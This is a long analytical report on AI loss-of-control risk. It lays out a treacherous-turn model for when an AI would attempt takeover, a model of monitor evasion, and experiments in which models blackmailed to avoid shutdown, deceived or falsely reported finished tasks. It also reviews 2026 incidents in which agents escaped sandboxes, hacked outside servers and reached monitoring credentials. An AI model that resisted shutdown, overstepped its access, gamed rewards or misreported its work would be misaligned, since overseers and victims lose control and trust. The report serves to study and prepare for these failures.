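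Baum and colleagues named this view the sordid stumble. It holds that an AI with bad aims will reveal them before it can hide them, and people will then reprogram it or switch it off. This requires the AI to misbehave before it has learned both that people object to what it is doing and how to fake better behaviour.

Today's language models don't fit that description very well. Training teaches them a great deal about what people object to before they act on anyone's behalf, so they start with half of what a deceiver needs. They aren't short of computing power either, since companies pay for them to reason at length before answering. Goertzel's argument is stronger on the other half, the ability to avoid detection, because models that deceive people still get caught.

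Training can also make deception a habit, without the AI needing to keep up an elaborate set of lies. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* points out that the people who train AIs are sometimes misinformed or confused, so they sometimes reward an AI for fooling them and punish one for telling the truth. For example, a coding AI that hides a failed test may get a better mark than one that reports it.

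Baum and colleagues observe that the success of a deception also depends on how hard people try to catch it, so a clumsy deceiver can succeed and a skilled one can fail. The damage from a stumble depends on what the AI controls. A chatbot that reveals bad aims embarrasses its developer, but an AI running a country's power stations might kill thousands of people by doing the same. Stumbles therefore cause failures between small and total only if people have already given AIs dangerous jobs. If developers respond to a stumble by training away the visible fault without finding its cause, the AI may become better at hiding, and a treacherous turn could still follow.

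### When an AI would stop waiting

Bostrom's argument assumes that an AI benefits from waiting, which may not be true. In an essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of going rogue with its best alternative. Which option the AI prefers depends on how likely it is to succeed at going rogue, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it would mind failing, and how content it is with the alternative.

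A simple version needs four quantities. Let *G* be what the AI gains by taking over, *L* what it loses if it tries and fails, *W* what waiting is worth to it, and *s* its chance of success if it tries now. On average, trying is worth *sG* − (1 − *s*)*L*. The AI tries when this is more than *W*, which is to say when

*s* > (*W* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose *G* = 100 and *L* = 10, and an AI is sure to win next year if it is still running with the same aims. If it has an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long, *W* is 80, and it will wait unless its chance of succeeding now exceeds 90/110, or about 82 per cent. If it expects its developers to replace it and has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting, *W* is 5, and it will try now if its chance of success exceeds 15/110, or about 14 per cent.

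If each AI acts as soon as it passes its threshold, the secure one fails about 18% of the time and the insecure one about 86%. Secure AIs therefore produce something close to the bimodal pattern. Insecure ones produce mostly failed attempts, but some of those could be terrible for people, because *L* measures only what the AI loses. An AI that released a virus and was then shut down would have failed by its own standards, however much harm the virus went on to do.

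Repeated attempts are also dangerous, even if each one is likely to fail. If five AIs in succession each have a 14 per cent chance of success, and people learn nothing in between, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even. But the first attempt will probably fail, which gives people a chance to learn from it.

Under the formula, deterring an AI makes its attempts rarer but much more likely to succeed. Raising *L* from 10 to 100, for example, moves the insecure AI's threshold from 14 to 53 per cent. Promising never to delete a model has a similar effect, because it raises *W*.

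However, *W* can be high for two different reasons. One AI waits because it expects to win later, while another is content with its ordinary work, and the two would look the same in the meantime. If an AI values its ordinary work more than taking over, so that *W* exceeds *G*, it won't attempt a takeover however likely it is to succeed. If an AI is ambitious, a promise that only keeps it running gives it more time to wait for a chance to win.

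An AI may also dislike what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. If this lowers the value of trying by 60, whether or not the AI succeeds, the insecure AI's threshold rises to 75/110, or 68 per cent. If it lowers the value by 100, the AI never tries. Carlsmith thinks such inhibitions would offer less protection against an AI that could easily take over in many different ways, since it could look for a way that it didn't mind. Such an AI's *s* would also be close to 1, so the loss *L* would hardly matter, and the AI would only have to prefer ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative.

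Present models seem to have little to gain by waiting to act, because they are soon replaced. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimates that developers release a major new model about every six months. But an AI that cares more about its goals than its own survival, and expects later models to share those goals, could wait through any number of replacements.

### Why some attempts would come too soon

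The argument so far assumes a single AI that judges its chances correctly and either wins everything or loses. In practice there will be many AIs, and the first attempt will come from the most impatient or overconfident of them. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. Human conspiracies often come to light because somebody moves before the others are ready.

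Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, though. Companies run millions of copies of a few models, and copies with the same aims and information may all decide to wait. Twenty copies of one model might in effect make a single decision. If they can also coordinate, they may wait until they could win together. Carlsmith thinks this coordinated advantage will be hard to prevent.

An AI may misjudge its chances of taking over the world because it has no practice at it. Suppose it waits until it believes it has an 82 per cent chance of success, but overestimates its chances by 30 percentage points. It will act when its real chance is 52 per cent, and fail about half the time. An AI that underestimates its chances will wait longer and be more likely to succeed when it acts. So errors of judgement tend to add failed attempts, even if AIs underestimate their chances as often as they overestimate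 them.

An AI might also succeed only partly, by hiding a copy of itself on an outside server, stealing a fortune or gaining control of one country's army. Unnoticed theft doesn't reduce the chance of a later takeover and may improve it, so a patient AI could steal a good deal. Taking control of an army is harder to hide. An AI that wants only enough money to keep itself running might have no interest in a takeover. It would steal the money as soon as it could, and its crimes could be serious without leading to anything worse.

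Many failures involve no plan. If an AI misreads a pressure gauge at a chemical works, the size of the accident depends on what is in the tank, not on the AI comparing *G* with *W*. Accidents like this can be almost any size, and they will probably get bigger as people connect AIs to bigger machines. They are unlikely to kill everyone, because an accident doesn't adapt when people try to stop it.

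Accidents could therefore have a heavy tail that stops short of extinction, while deliberate takeovers are nearly all or nothing. People would then see many mid-sized disasters, as in most of the scenarios whose costs Apollo estimated, and might conclude that they would get warning before an AI catastrophe. But a chemical explosion caused by an AI misreading a gauge would be very weak evidence about whether another AI was waiting for a chance to take over.

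### A model in which control slips gradually

EleutherAI published a mathematical model in 2026 in which people can lose control of AI without any system choosing a moment to act against them. The model covers the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee and correct, and each kind tends to produce more of itself. Labour is classified by task, so an AI that misbehaves on 5 per cent of its tasks contributes to both kinds.

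Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *c* = 1 − *u* the cooperative share, and *h* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. In simplified notation, the central equation is

*u*′ = *γ*(*P*/*F* − *u*)

Here *F* is all new production, *P* is the uncooperative part of it, and *γ* is how quickly new systems replace old ones. If new production is more uncooperative than the existing pool, the uncooperative share rises. The prime means change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per year, so with faster progress the share follows the same path in less time. Human labour stays constant, so *h* shrinks as AI labour grows.

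Uncooperative labour has two sources. Cooperative AIs and people produce some by accident, at a rate *k* that EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself at a rate *r*. Together they come to *B* = *k*(*c* + *h*) + *ru*. Developers intercept a fraction *x*, so

*P* = (1 − *x*)*B* and *F* = *c* + *h* + *ru* − *δxB*

where *δ* is the part of the intercepted work that goes to waste. A filter that blocks an output destroys the work, whereas retraining can turn it to good use.

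The fraction *x* depends on a race between monitoring and evasion. Let *d* be the stock of problems that developers have documented but not fixed, *f* the stock they have fixed, and *e* the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice. Then

*x* = *f*/(*d* + *f* + *e*)

*d*′ = *M*/*F* − *ρd* − *d*, *f*′ = *ρd* − *f*, *e*′ = *E*/*F* − *e*

People and cooperative AIs find new problems at rate *M*, and developers fix them at rate *ρ*. New ways to avoid detection arise at rate *E*, partly because uncooperative AIs work on them and partly because bigger, stranger systems are harder to monitor. Growth in AI labour dilutes all three stocks.

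For its central case, EleutherAI assumes that 5 per cent of AI labour is uncooperative today and that monitors catch half of it. It also assumes that leakage is about 6 per cent, that cooperative and uncooperative labour reproduce equally well, and that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring. Under these assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent.

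With the central values in the equations, negligible human labour and settled stocks, an uncooperative share of 10 per cent makes about 12 per cent of new production uncooperative, so the share rises. At a share of 40 per cent, about 39 per cent of new production is uncooperative, so the share falls. It settles at about 25 per cent, where developers have fixed only about a fifth of the misbehaviour. In less favourable cases the share does not settle at a level like this and rises to 100 per cent. The model therefore has two kinds of stable state, one with permanent but limited misbehaviour and one with total misbehaviour.

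Quite small changes determine which outcome occurs. Halving the leakage, tripling the investment in monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast is enough to keep the share below 10 per cent, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the limit of safety. Of all the combinations of values that EleutherAI sampled, 35 per cent ended well.

Failure in this model is smooth but can be quick. Among sampled paths that end with more than 20 per cent uncooperative labour, the median path crosses that line roughly 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, and the fastest tenth cross it at about the time the two are equal. Failure is smooth partly because the rates are held constant. When EleutherAI suddenly raised leakage to 90 per cent, to imitate the betrayal in the scenario *AI 2027*, the uncooperative share rose sharply. Even then, observed misbehaviour visibly rose and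 then fell, because the new uncooperative labour needed time to develop ways of hiding. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10 per cent would have taken about 30 times as much fixing and monitoring.

Observed misbehaviour gives some warning, but a limited one. If it is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 per cent, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29 per cent. But for every good path, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a clean record can't rule out a bad outcome. Bostrom reached much the same conclusion by imagining a single cunning AI, which this result doesn't require.

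However, the model can't show whether harm is bimodal, because it tracks shares of labour, not deaths. A world with 25 per cent uncooperative labour might have constant scandals or one enormous disaster. EleutherAI warns that the model is unreliable once the uncooperative pool is large, since it leaves out open conflict between the pools and policy changes by alarmed governments. Several of the rates are little more than guesses. The calibration also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself, but most of it doesn't. If only a tenth did, uncooperative labour would end up at about 1.5 per cent.

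The model also doesn't cover a perfect treacherous turn, in which an AI does every task properly until the day it strikes. Such an AI would count as cooperative until then, so there would be no hump. The hump appears only if an AI starts to misbehave before it has learned to hide, which is a version of Goertzel's assumption.

### Whether models misbehave on impulse or by plan

Experiments can partly show how closely real models resemble either picture. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes ordinary errors, such as accidental false statements, from strategic misbehaviour. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found both kinds of behaviour.

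Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent, as it would be if the model were pursuing a wrong goal, and how much varies from one attempt to the next. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks their errors varied as much as those of smaller models, or more. Hägele and colleagues expect occasional "industrial accidents" and less consistent pursuit of misaligned goals.

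That supports a heavy tail, with some reservations. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, so they were not much like deciding whether to betray one's developers. The trend on hard tasks was noisy. Combining several attempts also made the errors more consistent, and an AI with a plan could check its own work in the same way.

In other experiments, models did harm for a purpose. Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in invented scenarios, and some chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. According to Anthropic's account, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, the blackmail was a response to an imminent threat. In one case, an executive planned to shut the AI down that afternoon. Anthropic mentioned longer-term plots against people who were not yet a threat only as a hypothetical.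 In the waiting model, an AI with a few hours left has a *W* close to zero, so these results are weak evidence of what it would do if it felt secure.

Some failures are hard to classify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a two-week trial in which AI agents several times reported that they had finished a task when they had not. These false reports might have been lies or mistakes. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) found that some models deceived other models in games without being told to, and suggested that models might learn to keep up a scheme if they knew they would have more chances later.

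Yet models don't always take a selfish opportunity when time is short. A calculating player betrays its partner when a repeated game is about to end, because the partner will have no chance to retaliate. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an OpenAI model cooperated every time in a tournament where each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, even though it sometimes mentioned the time horizon in its reasoning. The model may not cooperate when more than points are at stake, but the result is evidence against assuming that any AI facing replacement will gamble.

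These models generally seem able to misbehave on purpose over minutes or hours, but nobody has shown one holding back for months. This fits early, clumsy attempts better than a treacherous turn. The evidence is biased, though, because the experimenters would not have caught a model that was good at waiting. The models tested in 2025 were also much weaker than the best ones now.

### What would favour each pattern

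According to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed a fairly quick shift from "seems fine" to "we lose", which now looks less likely because AI abilities have turned out so uneven. An AI that is brilliant at programming but poor at judging people may well try to escape or gain power and fail. If harm from misaligned AIs has a heavy tail, people should see failed attempts of this kind become more serious as models improve, with different models failing in different ways. A single deliberate attempt that killed hundreds of people would be strong evidence against the view that failures will be either small or total, since that view predicts almost no such events.

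The absence of medium-sized disasters so far is weak evidence for the bimodal view, because until recently no AI could have caused one. The evidence would be stronger if capable AIs ran power grids and laboratories for years with only trivial failures, but we would expect the same record if the AIs were safe.

Comparing how models behave with how they appear to behave would give better evidence. Developers can keep old models and re-examine them with new methods. According to EleutherAI, when Anthropic did this, the newer audits tended to find more misbehaviour in the same models. If the amount found eventually levels off, little was hidden. If it keeps rising, or if models behave well only when they can tell they are being tested, it becomes more plausible that a disaster would follow a long quiet period.

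Goertzel's proposal to look for treacherous turns in weaker AIs suggests a more direct test. Researchers could vary how long a model expects to stay in use and whether it expects its successor to share its aims, while giving it the same opportunity to misbehave each time. A model that misbehaves equally often under all these conditions is probably acting on impulse or making mistakes. If it behaves well when it expects to stay in use but badly when it expects to be replaced soon, it is weighing its chances, and its good behaviour is no reason to trust it with more power.

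## What AI incidents and emergency plans show about responding in time

Even a small failure can do permanent damage if nobody notices it for long enough. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) repeatedly did things nobody had asked them to do. People recovered from all the cases below, but in several the organisation running the AI found out late.

| Case | When people noticed | Who or what stopped it | What nobody could undo |
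|---|---|---|---|
| An agent buys eggs without approval (February 2025) | After the order went through | Nobody | Nothing important |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database (July 2025) | Within about a day | The user | Little, because a backup worked |
| Claude models break into outside organisations (from January 2026) | Up to about seven months later | In one case the model itself, in another a website's security system | The copying of passwords and private data |
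| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI after 11 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The copying of private code and data |
| Claude tries to plant malicious code in a public project (2026) | During the attempt | The project's maintainer | No known harm |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip (July 2026) | Police learned of it after 81 days | A spam filter | Nothing important |

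### Small cases

In the two 2025 cases, the person who gave the agent its task also bore the loss, so the mistake was hard to miss. *AI Is Not Waiting for Permission* (2026) describes how a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to check egg prices and the agent bought the eggs. In the other case, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an app. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost data that he could have recovered.

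Nobody was in that position when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

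The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also describes models running commands on other people's servers and bypassing restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It judged the impact of all these cases minimal, which seems fair, but a spam filter, rather than anyone supervising the model, kept the tip from doing harm. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, who would then have had 81 days to pursue the wrong person.

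### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had switched off many of the safeguards that its public products carry. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server that stores software packages. The server becomes their message board.
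- **26 May:** An agent uses the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity in late May.
- **4 July:** The agents overload the server and it fails. OpenAI treats this as a security incident and rebuilds the server, which happens to wipe the message board. It then resumes testing.
- **8 July:** The agents regain internet access and build a new message board.
- **11 July:** They run their own code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They are looking for answers to their test.
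- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible.
- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity. The same day, agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. It discloses its involvement the next day.

The managers who handled the July outage did not know that what their colleagues had seen in May was important. They repaired the server, but the agents were back online the day the rebuild finished and still had reasons to cheat.

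Hugging Face responded faster, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts through security alerts. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would usually have taken people days. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and access keys.

That repaired the systems but didn't undo every loss. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Even if a company replaces its stolen passwords, it can't be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

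OpenAI has a system that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, although OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done.

### Searching old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

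Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. In another, a newer model identified its target as real and stopped. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, also identified that it had reached a real company but continued and obtained several hundred rows of data.

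Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for outside reviewers. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The April break-in went unnoticed for about three months, mostly because nobody was looking, and then took about a day to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

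The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, similarly had no purpose-built system for watching a hacking exercise as it happened, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had deliberately given the model being tested, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer recognised the deception and refused.

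### What the incident data leave out

Individual cases can't show whether people are getting better at responding. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect reports of near misses as well as accidents so that investigators can look for patterns. Comparable records for AI are recent and don't measure whether responses are improving.

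METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, scores each case by how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived people. Twenty-five cases involved both. The scores don't measure the damage or how long it took to repair. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* is more useful for judging recoverability because it records whether a safeguard held and whether anyone suffered real harm. A useful record would also include four dates: when the failure began, when someone noticed it, when it stopped and when the victims finished repairing the damage.

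METR also wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers would need to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why an inquiry's terms matter. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the missed signs in May or the outage on 4 July. Outsiders would learn more about why OpenAI was slow to respond from those earlier events.

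### Where the time goes

Safety engineers often analyse accidents as failures in a loop. A controller receives readings from sensors, works out what the system is doing, chooses a response and carries it out. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this method to AI and look for faults and delays in each part of the loop. In an emergency, people have to detect the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act. They succeed if

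*detection* + *understanding* + *decision* + *action* < *time until the damage is permanent*

OpenAI detected the activity 11 days after 8 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. The agents had taken three days to get in. Even if OpenAI had understood the alert and stopped every test immediately, it would have acted eight days after the agents got in.

Detection depends on having a monitor in the right place and on the AI not tampering with it. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An AI trying to avoid detection could try to use those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

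People take longer to understand a problem when each of them has only part of the evidence, as happened at OpenAI. False alarms slow them further, because if 99 alarms in 100 are false, a tired reviewer will probably dismiss the real one too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

A decision can stall because nobody knows who has the authority to make it, or because everyone wants more evidence. OpenAI's new rule addresses the second problem. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, when before it could easily lead to more discussion. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. In some tests, Anthropic already uses a system that blocks a suspicious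 action before it happens and then alerts a person.

Even a quick decision can be hard to carry out. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Stopping an AI would take much longer if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

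A failure is easiest to repair when people have saved an earlier version they can restore. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. The company went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the training tasks and continued training.

### Plans for a worse emergency

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how prepared governments and companies were for an AI that people could not adequately constrain. They divided the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and found gaps in all three. Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relies mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring,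 with little independent checking. No clear threshold determines when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

They recommend a shared definition, regular drills, protection for whistleblowers and tracking of the computing power that AI uses. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but warn that these may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They say that containing such an AI requires advances in safety research, so a government that followed every other recommendation might still lack a reliable way to stop it.

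The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrowed a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the behaviours that would signal a threat, then record each documented case. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, chose seven:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- taking resources without permission
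- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- gradual drift away from aligned behaviour

They found that all seven behaviours had already appeared in experiments, other research or everyday use. They also propose a scale of warning levels. At Level 1 the behaviours appear only in research, at Level 2 in isolated real incidents, and at Level 3 they form a consistent pattern. By Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

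*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), rated the summer's incidents Level 2. The scale's short definition of Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear whether all four are required. IST identified three of the behaviours in the AISI case, and inventing identities to fool a maintainer looks a lot like concealment. Level 2 is defensible if Level 4 requires everything on the list, but if one item is enough, the world was already at Level 4. Governments would need to settle which reading applies before they tied any emergency power to the scale.

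The scale also records trouble better than it predicts it. An AI that behaved well while waiting for an opportunity would not raise the count, and a Level 5 warning would come after the remedies had failed.

In two tabletop exercises that IST ran in April and June 2025, participants talked through an urgent loss of control at a leading AI company. IST concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also held two exercises with AI companies in 2024, but these covered security incidents involving AI systems, not an AI that its own developer can't control.

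### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control qualifies as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can qualify even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

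Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, agree to send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms.

These deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. In the 2026 cases, most of the delay came before that. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its alert, and Anthropic notified the victims of its first three cases within four days of starting its search. A stricter reporting deadline would have saved a few days at most, but a duty to monitor tests as they ran could have saved weeks or months.

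The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, would leave a wider gap. It would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would also require them to report certain events, including sabotage of a shutdown instruction and any incident with at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the reporting duty would not cover events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in, Claude's four break-ins and the AISI case all happened during tests.

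### When switching off costs too much

Having the power to shut an AI down doesn't mean that anyone will want to use it. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a shutdown would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Switching off is worth it, on average, when *pH* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose *H* is $100 million. If pausing a laboratory test costs $10,000, staff should pause it when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in 10,000. If the AI runs a payment network and an outage costs $20 million, they should wait until the chance exceeds one in five. They may need hours to gather that much evidence, while the AI keeps running. Dependence on AI therefore slows the response even if the off switch works perfectly and everyone behaves sensibly.

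OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense for tests. In a hospital's medication system, it could interrupt treatment whenever staff took too long to explain an alarm. A hospital could lower *C* by keeping an older system ready or by shutting down only the misbehaving part.

The 2026 incidents barely tested this problem, because OpenAI's products stayed available throughout. OpenAI does say that pausing its research brought significant costs and delays, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. An event in August 2025 gives a better indication of what a public shutdown would be like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, customers protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for those who paid. Those customers had lost a chatbot they liked, and a newer one was available. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depended on to operate would be much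 harder.

Defenders may need AI as well. If Hugging Face had relied on the same model that was attacking it to investigate the attack, shutting down every copy would have stopped the attack but also left Hugging Face without its means of investigating.

### Why easy recoveries are weak evidence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled hackers, but they made little effort to hide from OpenAI. They wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and they used a company server so heavily that it crashed. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI did not report any attempt to resist when staff began stopping the runs. An AI trying to keep operating would have had good reason to avoid the crash, and OpenAI might then have taken much longer than 11 days.

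Ordinary users have more protection than these cases suggest. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. Both companies have since added monitoring. These changes make a repeat of the same failure less likely.

These incidents are weaker evidence about an AI that actively works against its monitors. One of the outside investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The record also includes only the failures that somebody found. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. People could hardly have read that many, but the method would fail if the reviewing model tried to protect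 the model under review.

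## How completely worms and botnets have been removed

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because the models were still running on its own computers. Programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers are harder to stop, and people have been trying since 1988. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, usually through a security flaw or a weak password. A botnet is a network of infected machines that someone controls remotely, often without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to steal money, send spam or knock a website offline by having every machine contact it at once. Many worms build botnets, but botnets can also grow in other ways, such as through infected email attachments.

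### Three results that people call success

When police say they have taken down a botnet, they usually mean they have cut its operators off from the infected machines. The machines still carry the malware (malicious software), but nobody can send them new commands. Cleaning the machines means removing the malware. Eradication means removing every copy, so that the infection can't return unless somebody releases it again.

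| Case | Operators cut off? | Machines cleaned? | Eradicated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | It took no orders | Yes, within days | In effect, yes |
| Conficker, 2009 | Almost completely | Slowly, with nearly a million left after six years | No |
| Mirai, 2016 | Its creators were, but others had the code | Often only until the next infection | No |
| Emotet, 2021 | For almost ten months | Yes, by a mass uninstall | No |
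| Mozi, 2023 | Apparently | Some, for a time | No |
| PlugX, 2025 | Yes | About 4,258 computers and networks in the United States | Probably not |
| Sality, 2026 | Yes | Left to the owners | No |

The Morris worm came closest to eradication. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988, and by a rough estimate it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. It destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself onto machines that already had it until they were too overloaded to do other work. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it could get back in through the same flaws. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and quickly distributed fixes, and most sites recovered within days. The network was small and its machines mostly had expert administrators, whereas later worms infected millions of home computers whose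 owners had never heard of them.

### Why a partial cleanup does not last

A simple model from epidemiology explains why infections can persist even when people keep removing them. Suppose that an infected machine would infect others at a rate *b* per day if all the machines it reached were vulnerable and clean. Owners clean infected machines at a rate *r* per day, and a cleaned machine can catch the malware again. If *i* is the infected share of vulnerable machines, its rate of change is

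*bi*(1 − *i*) − *ri*

New infections slow down as *i* rises, because more of the machines that the malware reaches already have it. If *r* is greater than *b*, the infection dies out. If *r* is smaller, the infection settles at the level where the two terms are equal:

*i* = 1 − *r*/*b*

With *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, 40 per cent of vulnerable machines stay infected, however long the owners keep cleaning at that rate.

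After one big cleanup, the infection climbs back to this level. If police removed 99 per cent of the infections in a day and changed nothing else, it would return to half its old level in about 23 days. Patching, installing an update that closes the flaw, has a more lasting effect because it takes machines out of the vulnerable pool. If owners patch a share *v* of the machines, the infected share of the original pool settles at 1 − *v* − *r*/*b*. In this example, patching 40 per cent of the machines would end the outbreak, even with the other 60 per cent still vulnerable.

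In practice, rates change over time and not every machine can reach every other. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tried epidemic models on almost six years of data on the Conficker worm but decided against them, partly because different combinations of parameter values could fit the data equally well. Epidemic models are therefore more useful for explaining why an infection persists than for predicting how large it will be.

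### When the operators are gone but the infection remains

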